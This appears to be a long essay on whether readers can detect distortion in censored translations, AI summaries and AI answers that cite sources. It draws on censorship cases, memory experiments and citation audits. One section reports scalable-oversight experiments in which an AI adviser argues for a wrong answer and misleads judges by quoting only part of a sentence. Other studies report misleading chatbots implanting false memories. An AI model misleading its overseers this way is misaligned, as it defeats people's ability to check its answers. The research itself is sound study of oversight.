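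Qiu Xiaolong is unusual because he writes crime novels in English but grew up in China and can read the Chinese translations of them. He told the Taipei Times (2013) that he had reluctantly agreed to some alterations, and that his publishers made others after he had approved what he took to be the final text. He said some of these were so ridiculous that they "made the book incoherent". After three such experiences, he refused to let a fourth novel appear in China.

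Readers without the original might notice that a censored plot is incoherent, but they could just as well blame the author or the translator, and they would still have to guess what the missing parts contained. When Qiu complained about the muddle, he already knew what his story was supposed to be. Incoherence can prompt someone to look for another edition, but Qiu's complaint isn't evidence that any reader did so.

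### Thirty years for *The Second Sex*

Simone de Beauvoir published *The Second Sex*, her study of the position of women, in French in 1949. The English translation appeared in America in 1953, according to Glazer's *A Second Sex*. Its translator, Howard Parshley, was a zoologist who had never translated professionally from French. He made substantial cuts that the publisher, Knopf, demanded, and nobody drew attention to them until the philosopher Margaret Simons published an essay about them in 1983, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Sex*. Arp's *The Second Sex by Simone de Beauvoir* estimates that about 15% of the French text was cut, while The Independent's *The Second Sex, By Simone de Beauvoir* puts the figure at around 20%.

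These cuts should have been much easier to find than those made in China or Franco's Spain. They were made because the publisher wanted a shorter book, so no state was involved and nobody risked punishment for pointing them out. Any good library could supply the French edition, and plenty of English-speaking academics read French. But presumably few people compared the two versions, because those who read French well used the original and those who relied on Parshley had no reason to open it. Beauvoir doesn't seem to have known the extent of the problem either. She wrote to Simons that she was "dismayed to learn" how badly Parshley had misrepresented her. The literary scholar Toril Moi quotes the letter in a passage reproduced on Dempsey's website.

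Simons's discovery had no effect on Random House, which owned the English rights, according to the same passage. Moi notes in *While We Wait* (2024, first published in 2002) that scholars had known about the bad translation since 1983, but English-speaking readers still had to use it. A complete translation came out almost 60 years after the first. The Independent's reviewer then called the cuts an "unsettling revelation", although Simons had revealed them about a quarter of a century earlier.

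To judge whether a distortion has been exposed, we therefore also have to ask who knows about it. Specialists knew about this one for decades while other people kept buying the old, cut translation, which carried no warning.

### Finding cuts by computer

These discoveries depended on somebody choosing to compare two particular texts. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* describes a program that does most of the comparing automatically, and does it for people who can't read the translation. It works as follows:

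1. Google's translation software translates the Chinese edition back into English, a step called back-translation. The program now has two English texts and splits both into paragraphs.
2. A language model turns each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares every original paragraph with every back-translated one by *cosine similarity*. For vectors u and v this is u·v / (|u||v|), which gets closer to 1 the more nearly the two vectors point in the same direction.
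3. The program matches the paragraphs one to one, looking for the set of pairs with the best total score. It does not count a pair as similar if its score falls below a set threshold.
4. Inside each matched pair of paragraphs, it does the same again with sentences. It marks a sentence without a partner as possibly cut, and a sentence with a low-scoring partner as possibly altered.
5. A person checks what the program has marked and decides whether the meaning really changed.

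The one-to-one rule matters because neighbouring paragraphs in a book are often about the same thing. Suppose the original has paragraphs A, B and C, and the translation has only X and Y. A scores 0.9 with X, C scores 0.85 with Y, and B, which the publisher cut, scores 0.7 with X because it continues the subject of A. If each original paragraph simply took its closest match, B would pair with X and appear to have survived. When X can have only one partner, the best total comes from pairing A with X and C with Y, and B is left over. (These numbers are invented.)

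The researchers tried this on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. They counted 31 sentences cut from the Chinese edition, including five whole paragraphs, plus one word cut and one changed. Fourteen of the sentences were about Gao Xingjian, who won the 2000 Nobel Prize in Literature, or his work. Six were about the Cultural Revolution and four about the Tiananmen killings. They counted a sentence on two topics once under each, so the number of separate sentences may be slightly lower than 31. One of the cut sentences was about book censorship, so the publisher removed a passage that might have made readers suspicious.

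The program assumes that each sentence in the original corresponds to one sentence in the translation, but translators often split or join sentences. In the researchers' example, if a translator splits "Wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" into two sentences, the program matches the first and wrongly reports the second as missing. The researchers suggest joining each apparently missing sentence to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity score goes up. If it does, the two probably belong together and nothing has been cut.

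A false alarm of this kind wastes a checker's time but does little harm, because a person looks at every suspected cut. Missed cuts are more serious, because if the program wrongly finds a good match for a deleted sentence, nobody is alerted to it. The researchers did not report how often this happened, so the chapter shows that the method can find cuts but not how many it misses. Some of the translation services that the Citizen Lab tested also drop sensitive sentences themselves, so anyone who used one of them for the first step might blame a publisher for the software's omissions.

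The researchers also gave ChatGPT a short English passage about Gao with its Chinese translation and asked whether any sentence was missing. ChatGPT correctly identified the gap and offered censorship and a wish for brevity as possible explanations. Offering both was sensible, since comparing two texts can't establish why they differ. The test used only one passage, and asking whether a sentence was missing hinted that one might be. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so finding such a gap is probably easy now, but someone still has to have both texts and think to ask.

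### Does exposure make people look?

The program's makers also built a website that shows the English and Chinese versions of Knight's chapter side by side, with the cut passages in yellow and translated into Chinese. They hoped to trigger the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. The researchers think censors prefer cuts that leave no trace because a reader who knows about a cut may look for the missing text.

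Sales of Joseph Esherick's family history of China are at least consistent with this. The Chinese edition, which carried a notice about the cuts, reached fourth place on the non-fiction bestseller list of Sina, a Chinese web portal, according to PEN America. Nobody can say how well it would have sold without the notice. Two larger studies give better evidence of what people do when they can get outside information, and their results are rather different.

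The first study concerns East Germany in 1989, the year its communist government collapsed. In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) asked whether people turned against state news when they could see that it was leaving out or falsifying events. Many East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach everyone. The researchers combined 17,551 approval ratings of state media from weekly surveys with daily data on what West German news programmes had reported. This let them compare places with and without reception, and periods when the Western news carried different stories.

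People with access to West German television strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship on state news. The study compared both places and times, which makes this finding more convincing than a comparison of regions alone. People in areas with good reception might have disliked the government for many other reasons, but most of those wouldn't rise and fall with the content of the Western news. The study measured disapproval, but not whether viewers could name an omitted event. It also covers a year of mass protest, when people had unusually strong reasons to follow the news and compare versions of it.

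Western television did not always have this effect. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), cited by Chen and Yang, found that watching it made East Germans *more* supportive of their government. The two findings may well be compatible, because having access to another channel for many years is different from seeing that channel report an event that your own news has just denied. Gläßel and Paula also warn that the backlash can hit honest news organisations, because careful editors hold back unverified stories and critics can wrongly call this censorship.

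Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of access directly by giving Chinese students a way around internet censorship. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing and set aside 331 who already used such tools. They randomly gave two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to software that opened blocked foreign websites. Separately, they randomly chose about two-thirds of the students with and without the software to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. These students received newsletters about foreign news sites for two months, then quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer for the next two. Students with the software could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

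Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it, compared with 86% of those who won a free subscription to a video service. Even the students who used the software regularly spent virtually no time on foreign news. Fewer than 1% of the students were unaware that China censors the internet, so ignorance of censorship can't explain this. They disagreed about how much it removed, and many seem to have thought that foreign news would add little to what they already read.

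Small payments changed this. The encouraged students spent 5.6 minutes a week on *The New York Times* while the quizzes ran, and kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23% of them later paid to renew their access. At the end of the experiment, they correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored, but did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They also came to believe that domestic news was more heavily censored, and their trust in the central government was about 21% lower than that of students who had not been exposed to foreign news.

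Fear could also explain the initial lack of interest, because the students knew that the software recorded what they visited. The payments are the better evidence against this, since a student who was truly afraid of the authorities would hardly take the risk for $2.50. Chen and Yang argue that the students can't have been very worried about being watched, because most of them used the software to look at pornography at least once. That argument is weak, because a student willing to risk that embarrassment might still have feared the political consequences of reading foreign news.

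The newsletters told the students where to look, but their reading barely changed until the quizzes gave them a reason to visit the site. This suggests that Yang's advice in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), that "we need to tell people where to look", isn't enough.

One incident in the experiment does support the Streisand effect. In April 2016 the authorities blocked *The Economist* because of its coverage of China's leaders, and a group of students who noticed the block then spent significantly more time on the magazine. They responded to a particular act of censorship they could see, though they had not responded in the same way to knowing generally that censorship existed. Readers of a book with a hidden cut have only that general knowledge.

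Censored news also spread rather slowly between students. When a student who actively read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little to inform the rest of the students, given how few had access before the experiment. But they could only measure what passed between roommates, so students may have told others too.

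These results come from students at elite universities, about a quarter of whom left the study before the final survey, and other people may behave differently. The contrast with East Germany still makes sense, because East Germans could turn on a West German channel in their own language. Many did so for the entertainment and came across outside information without looking for it. The students had to install software, choose a foreign site and expect to learn something worth the trouble. In both places, outside information changed opinions once people had taken it in.

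### The cuts nobody found

The historical record includes only the censored translations that somebody discovered, so it is easy to overestimate how well discovery works. A historian listing censored translations in 1982 would have left out *The Second Sex* because it looked complete. Any average of the time from publication to exposure has the same flaw, because it includes the thirty years that Simons's discovery took but excludes cuts that are still hidden, which may have gone unnoticed for longer.

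The number of unchecked books is also very large. Chinese publishers acquired the rights to 16,115 foreign titles in 2012 alone, according to PEN America. If they secretly cut passages from only 1% of those, that would be about 160 books, far more than the cases PEN describes. We can't tell from the known cases whether the true rate is higher or lower.

Fame affects which cases people find. Clinton and Kissinger had staff, large publishers and reporters interested in their books, whereas a little-known novelist may have nobody to read the translation. Exposure also requires someone who objects to the changes. The Taiwanese edition of *Living History* had its own changes, including a word that accused China of "trampling" on human rights, which Clinton had not written. Simon & Schuster complained about the mainland edition, whose changes made Clinton sound milder about China. The word "trampling"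 made her sound harsher, and Clinton, who was best placed to object, may not have minded.

The Spanish archive avoids part of this problem because it records what the censors demanded, whether or not anybody later noticed the results, but it misses voluntary cuts. The 31 sentences from Knight's book don't give a general rate either, because they come from one chapter that the researchers used as a demonstration. To learn how common hidden cuts are, somebody would have to compare randomly chosen translations with their originals.

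## Can people judge a summary or translation when they cannot read the original?

Historians can only count the censored translations that somebody exposed. Experimenters can count how many people notice an error, because they plant the errors themselves or know the right answer in advance. They have done this with machine translations, with stories that only an adviser could read, and with a video that people had watched a day or two earlier. When people did well, they usually had something besides the text to rely on, such as a second adviser with a reason to expose the first.

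### Fluent translations that are wrong

People who assess machine translation distinguish *fluency*, which is how well formed a sentence is in the reader's language, from *adequacy*, which is how much of the original's meaning it carries. Suppose a foreign leaflet warns against taking a tablet with alcohol. The translation "Not to take tablet together the alcohol" is bad English but conveys the warning. "Take the tablet with alcohol" is fluent, but it reverses the warning and could hurt someone. A reader who knows only English can judge the fluency of these translations but not their adequacy.

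Readers therefore tend to treat fluency as a guide to adequacy. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a paper on how ordinary users cope with imperfect translations, cites two earlier findings. Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that fluency errors affected people's reported trust in translation software more than adequacy errors did. Robertson and Díaz (2022) found that people used fluency errors as a shortcut for judging the quality of a whole translation.

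Judging accuracy by fluency makes some sense, because software that garbles grammar has probably garbled some of the meaning too. But this shortcut stops working once the software writes good sentences whether or not the meaning is right. It never worked against human censors, who left the grammar intact.

Reported trust describes how people feel, and someone who distrusts a translation may still act on it for lack of anything better. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* adds that users don't understand how the software can fail or how much can go wrong in translation generally. Anyone who thinks translating means replacing each word with its equivalent has little reason to suspect a fluent sentence.

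### Translating the text back again

One common remedy is back-translation, the first step in the program that found the cuts in Sabina Knight's book. Anyone can do it by using the software to translate a translation back into the original language. According to *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022), users and researchers have relied heavily on back-translation without knowing how reliable it is. In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues that the paper cites, back-translations increased people's trust in the software but did not help them identify or improve poor translations, which is arguably worse than having no effect.

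Translating a sentence back into its original language can hide a mistake. Suppose someone writes "We ate lunch by the bank", meaning a river bank, and the software gives "Almorzamos junto al banco". In Spanish, *banco* means a bench or a place that keeps money, so a reader in Madrid pictures the wrong scene. Translated back, the sentence becomes "We ate lunch by the bank", which looks perfect. The software can also translate a sentence correctly and then make a mistake on the way back, which makes a good translation look bad.

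A later experiment, *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), found better results for the method. Each person saw 20 examples of an English text with a Spanish machine translation and judged each translation twice, once unaided and once with one of four randomly assigned kinds of help. Two kinds assessed the translation directly, either by highlighting errors or by having a language model explain what was wrong. The other two left the judging to the user, who got either a back-translation or a table of questions and answers for comparing the original with the translation.

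Everything except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The table helped most, with larger gains than the highlights or the explanations. Highlighting was probably weak because it marks words the user can't read, without showing what difference they make. A table can show that the trial reported 11 minutes but the translation gives 41, a difference any user can see is important.

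The direct assessments also made people change their minds more often, including from right to wrong, which is a form of overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong). People who couldn't judge the translation had no way to judge an assessment of it either. A back-translation or a table at least gave them two things to compare in a language they knew.

It is unclear why back-translation helped here but not in the earlier experiment. The tasks were different, and translation software had improved in the meantime, so translating the text back would be less likely to add new mistakes.

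The people who improved also had the original, like someone sending a message abroad who can read what they wrote but not its translation. A back-translation into English wouldn't help a Spanish recipient who knows no English, because they couldn't read it. Readers of AI answers are mostly in the recipient's position, and the evidence about recipients is less encouraging. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* notes that extra information made recipients of translated messages *feel* that they understood more, but that it was unclear whether they had grasped what the sender meant.

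### One adviser or two

Another group of experiments comes closer to the receiver's position. To study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, researchers gave a judge a question about a short story and two possible answers, but withheld the story. Advisers who had read it argued for an answer and could quote from the text. In *consultancy*, the judge heard one adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer. In *debate*, two advisers defended opposite answers.

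Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran both versions, with human advisers and with AI ones. The judges were human throughout, and chose the right answer this often:

| Advisers | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74% | 84% |
| AI | 80% | 78% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers put the practical ceiling at 92.5%, because even people with unlimited time to read such stories get some questions wrong. A second human adviser therefore closed more than half of the remaining gap to that ceiling, though the evidence for this is moderate (p = 0.04). A second AI adviser made no detectable difference.

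Judges with a single, possibly dishonest adviser still did much better than chance, at 74%, presumably because a wrong answer is harder to defend with real quotations. But they knew that the adviser might be defending a falsehood. Someone who asks a chatbot about insomnia tablets doesn't usually suspect this, so 74% may overstate how well ordinary readers would do.

In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure of their answer were right only 88% of the time. Some judges did much better than others. The top two got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill, because some of them were lucky, but luck alone can't easily explain a perfect score over 36 debates.

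Two earlier experiments found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with the passage, along with arguments for the possible answers and supporting excerpts from the text. One question asked what clearly showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. A competent writer could argue for either the right answer, that he didn't realise people would treat him as a celebrity in a bar, or the wrong one, his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

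*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, and judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments and had little encouragement to abstain. Two people rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10. Arguments for right answers scored higher, but the average across all arguments was above 7, so those for wrong answers can't have been obviously bad. Judges gave the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments and were told to abstain unless they were 75% sure, rather than 60%. Some of that reduction must come from answering fewer questions. Still, declining to answer is sensible when one can't check the text, and readers of AI answers can do it too.

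The 2023 judges had only the advisers to rely on, so they had more to learn from the arguments than people who could skim the passage. The advisers also had more rounds to answer each other. Either difference could explain why debate helped in 2023 but not in 2022.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, examined 953 judgements by people, of which 161 (17%) were wrong. With one adviser, by far the most common cause was that the judge failed to extract the key evidence. With two, the adviser with the right answer had usually argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations and sometimes by repeating old ones instead of offering new evidence. In a debate, finding the missing evidence is largely the job of the opponent, who has read the story, while a person with one adviser has to work out alone what is missing. A normal AI answer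 is like having one adviser, and nobody in the conversation has a reason to bring up what it left out.

### What a checked quotation proves

A program checked the advisers' quotations against the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI judges and adapted its instructions from Khan and colleagues, describes this check. After the advisers finish, the program marks a quotation as verified if the exact string of characters appears in the story, and as unverified if it doesn't. The instructions tell the judge not to trust unverified quotations.

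This stops an adviser from inventing a quotation or changing a number inside one, but not from quoting only part of a sentence. The invented page about insomnia tablets says that the trial "was too short to show the effects of long-term use". An adviser could claim that the trial had looked into long-term use and quote "show the effects of long-term use" as proof. The claim would be false even though the quoted words appear on the page. To correct it, an honest opponent would only need to quote the three words before them, "too short to".

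Michael and colleagues think that poor quoting is one reason why a second AI adviser didn't help. Their AI advisers quoted less than half as densely as the human ones. They also repeated themselves, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was redundant, compared with 3% for people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotations, because the AI advisers of 2023 were probably worse than people at arguing in other ways too. Today's models are far more capable and would surely quote better, which would make an honest adviser more useful but would also help an adviser defending the wrong answer.

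### People who had seen the original

Sim, Eiger and Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026) tested whether having seen the original protects people from distortion in a summary. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched one of two versions of a 25-second animated video in which a car hits a pedestrian. One version had a stop sign at the junction, and the other had a yield (give way) sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read an AI-written summary of the video and then took a recognition test of 12 questions, each with two possible answers.

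Of the 328 people in the analysis, those whose summary matched the video identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong sign. Someone who had forgotten the sign and guessed would be right half the time, so a score below 50% suggests that many people were answering from the summary. They hadn't forgotten the video as a whole, since 96.6% correctly answered whether it took place by day or at night.

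Watching the video didn't protect viewers from the error, because they had only their memory of it when they read the summary. To catch the error, they would have had to recall the sign unprompted and notice that the summary described it differently. Few people pay close attention to a road sign while watching a car hit someone. The false sentence also fitted everything else they remembered, so they had no reason to question it.

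The timing of the summary made things worse, because Sim and colleagues' participants read it just before the test, when their memory of the video was at least a day old. SmarterArticles traces the design to experiments that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues published in 1978. In those experiments, 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident, and some then received false information about the sign. The false information misled people more when they received it just before the test than when they received it straight after the slides.

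Loftus and her colleagues concluded that people build later information into their memory of an event. Some viewers may instead have missed the sign and believed the summary, or remembered the sign correctly but trusted the summary over their own memory. A two-choice test can't easily separate these possibilities, but in all of them people gave a wrong account of something they had watched.

The 39-point gap may partly reflect accurate summaries refreshing people's memories, as well as harm from the misleading ones. The researchers also planted the error in the misleading summaries by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how mistakes that AI systems make on their own would affect people.

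Those mistakes were often much cruder. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the two videos, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Some added pedestrians and vehicles that weren't there. Most people who had watched the video would probably notice that the collision was missing, though the experiment didn't test this. Their memory may be less useful for checking details. Someone who hadn't watched the video couldn't check either the main event or the details, and a summary without the collision would describe an uneventful junction.

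Another experiment found a weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that people who read a misleading AI summary of an article had only slightly more false memories than people who got honest information or none, and the difference could have been due to chance. However, participants could answer "unsure", an option that the two-choice test did not give people who had doubts. People who *discussed* the article with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also studied conversation in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a video of a crime and had some of them answer a chatbot's questions about it, five of which were misleading. The chatbot increased false memories. Perhaps people are more likely to accept a false premise when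 they answer a question that assumes it than when they read it in a sentence.

Even readers who doubt an answer may end up accepting its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three tasks to do with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated over an answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the error. The participants were mostly students who had limited time and were told to use the chatbot, so people with more time and freedom might do better.

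### A news story rewritten a hundred times

AI systems increasingly pass text to one another before a person reads it. For instance, one program may condense a news report and another may rewrite it for a phone screen. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this by making Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash play the telephone game. They gave the model a text and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the earlier versions, then got the result and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times for each text.

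One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on renovating libraries. It contained 26 trackable details. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The story shrank to about 50 words. The model mostly deleted details without replacing them, so the remaining text was coherent and still on topic.

Some kinds of detail lasted much better than others.

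| Kind of detail | Example from the story | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% |
| Vote | 6–3 | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations, hedges | 62% in favour; costs "likely to increase" | Under 25% |

A single rewriting removed about half of the hedges. This matters more than the result after 100 steps, because few texts are rewritten anywhere near 100 times before someone reads them. The model was told to share the important parts, which encouraged cuts, so these figures don't show what it would do if asked to preserve everything.

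In Ghafouri and Ferrara's second experiment, tentative texts became more confident and confident texts became more cautious. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and scored the wording from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty). The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and by the end of the chain all scored near 4.4. The confident versions shifted more than the tentative ones, which complicates their worry that losing hedges makes tentative claims look certain. A reader who sees only a moderately confident final text can't tell whether the original called the claim speculation or a mathematical fact.

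Among five social media posts about changing jobs, rewriting lowered the emotional intensity of one full of exclamation marks from 5.05 to 1.50 on a seven-point scale. A milder post fell only from 4.02 to 3.17. Anyone comparing the rewritten posts would conclude that the calmer writer had felt more strongly.

The rewritten versions also showed less disagreement than the originals. When a text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, the rewritten versions kept fewer than one on average. They tended to present a framework for thinking about the issue instead of saying that people disagreed about it. In a separate test with arguments about housing and campus speech, arguments that people generally find persuasive survived better than weaker but valid ones, while arguments for and against survived about equally. A reader checking for political slant would therefore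 have found almost none, but would still have missed most of what the original said.

The researchers then had people read either the originals or the versions that had gone through 100 steps. Readers rated the rewritten versions as more credible and polished than the originals. They also remembered fewer facts, as expected, since most of the facts were gone. The credibility ratings are better evidence that readers missed the loss, because people who sensed that two-thirds of the details were missing would be unlikely to trust the text more. The shortness of the rewritten texts could act as a warning, as Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest, but plenty of accurate news items are 50 words long.

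Readers did notice that the rewritten material seemed less balanced. They can see this without the original, because a text that gives one view looks more one-sided than a text that gives three. But the number of views is a poor clue to whether a text has been distorted, since the original can be one-sided too, and a one-sided text can be accurate.

### Which errors leave a trace?

A reader who has only the text can notice when a sentence conflicts with something else, such as grammar, another sentence or the reader's own knowledge. For example, the library story says that 62% of residents support the renovation, 27% oppose it and 11% are undecided, which adds up to 100%. If a model changed 62 to 72, a careful reader could find the error by adding up the numbers. If the model gave only the altered figure, the reader would have nothing to add up. Percentages had a half-life of one to three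 steps in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, so rewriting quickly removes the extra details needed for this kind of check.

Readers can therefore detect altered facts and added falsehoods from the text alone only when something else in it contradicts them. This may often happen in a long, detailed answer, but a short summary gives readers less to compare. The wrong road sign contradicted nothing else in the summary, and even people who had seen the correct sign mostly missed the error.

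Readers who can't see the original can notice an omission only when the remaining text depends on what was cut, as when cuts muddled Qiu Xiaolong's plots. The rest of a text rarely depends on a hedge or counter-argument in this way. Tone is no better a guide, since the most tentative and the most confident of the sweetener texts ended up sounding almost the same.

Clumsy grammar is among the easiest flaws for readers to notice, but it can mislead them about a translation's accuracy. It makes them distrust translations that may be accurate, while fluent writing reassures them about translations that may be inaccurate. As models write better, readers will notice fewer errors through bad grammar, whether or not the models make fewer errors.

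## How often do AI answers misreport the sources they cite?

Experiments with planted errors show which errors readers miss. To measure how many errors readers meet in ordinary use, researchers collect real AI answers and compare them with the pages they cite. In recent audits, the share of statements that the cited source doesn't support ranges from about 4% to more than 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers counted. The audits' findings are more consistent about the kind of failure. When a source doesn't support a statement, it usually doesn't contain the claim at all, and only occasionally contradicts it.

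### Citation recall and citation precision

*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of the citations that support their statement. Suppose an AI system answers a question about the invented insomnia tablet with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
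| The trial had 400 participants. | The trial page | Yes |
| | A news report about the trial | Yes |
| People who took the tablet fell asleep 11 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. | The trial page | Yes |
| | A sleep clinic's home page | No |
| They also rated their sleep as better. | The trial page | No, it contradicts this |
| The tablet is safe to take for years. | None | – |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 60%.

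Precision and recall can each be misleading on their own. If the system deleted every citation except the first, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 25%. Attaching ten pages to every statement might improve recall, but readers would open many useless links.

Neither measure shows whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the model based the sentence on the cited page. A citation that the system attached after the model wrote the sentence from memory still counts as good under both measures if the page supports the sentence.

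In an early study of AI search engines, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements, as reported in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2025). Those systems are long out of date, but the figure is a useful baseline for newer ones.

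### Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending searches to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers had a language model split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited. Each claim got one of five verdicts.

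| Verdict | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Something that implies the claim | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Something that contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a fly-by) | 2.7% |
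| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0% |

"Omitted" is a confusing term here, because it means the Overview added something its sources lack. Omitted claims were about 2.6 times as common as contradicted ones, and together the two made up the 11.0% of claims without proper support.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, even though none of the cited pages mentions it. The 11.0% is also probably too high, because the researchers didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos, which Overviews often cite. If social media supported all the claims marked unsupported in Overviews that cited it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims based on live information were also wrongly marked unsupported. Overviews take weather forecasts from a Google feed, and the cited weather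 pages had often changed by the time the researchers copied them. However, the model that split the answers into claims missed about one fact in six, so nobody checked those.

Most answers can contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. The average Overview contained about 13 claims, and in 58% of Overviews the cited pages failed to support at least one claim. Only 2.7% of Overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims. A typical reader therefore gets an answer that is mostly right but has a flaw somewhere, which is harder to guard against than an answer that is wrong throughout.

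Xu and colleagues found little connection between how credible a cited website was and how well the AI's claims matched it.

### Medical questions

Health was the best category in that audit, with support for 94.8% of claims. A few months later, a larger test of medical questions produced a very different result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of them.

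The researchers used a classifier, a model that sorts statements into supported and unsupported, to compare 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them. It classified only 47.1% as supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found support for 67 and the classifier found support for only 54. After correcting for the classifier's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting these as unsupported, as citation recall does, would lower the share to about 40%.

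This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 94.8%, but that figure came from only 74 health Overviews, which answered trending searches. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described a particular person's case. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas the medical audit checked each statement only against its own citations. A correct statement with the wrong link would fail the medical audit, but it would pass Xu and colleagues' audit if another cited page supported it.

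Agnoli and colleagues then used a language model to score the Overviews against the physicians' lists. On average, the Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. For 2,065 questions the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made such a claim.

Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate or complete. Those with no citations scored about the same as the rest (40.4% and 39.2%). The model may mostly answer from its training, with the system finding matching pages afterwards. Alternatively, the model may have learned from the same pages, or the pages may be out of date. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. Classifier errors also make any real connection between citation support and answer quality look weaker than it is. Still,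 a reader who confirms a sentence by opening its link learns little about whether a doctor would approve of the whole answer.

### Videos, forum comments and ten chatbots

Video is slower to check than text because a reader can't skim it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for claims backed by YouTube videos and collected 11,943 claims that each cited one video. They then used three language models to judge whether the video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judging model and the subject.

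Most of the failures were details that the video didn't contain, such as an exact date or a name, or claims that exaggerated its content. Extra details are a problem for readers because they make a claim sound better researched. Some of these details may have been visible on screen. When the researchers gave one judge the video itself for a sample of claims, roughly a quarter of those that had looked unsupported turned out to be supported.

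Forum comments raise a different problem, because a system has to combine many people's experiences. Reddit Answers, a feature of the forum site Reddit, writes answers from users' comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) checked 2,000 claims from these answers with two automatic checkers. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and the other found none for 11.0%.

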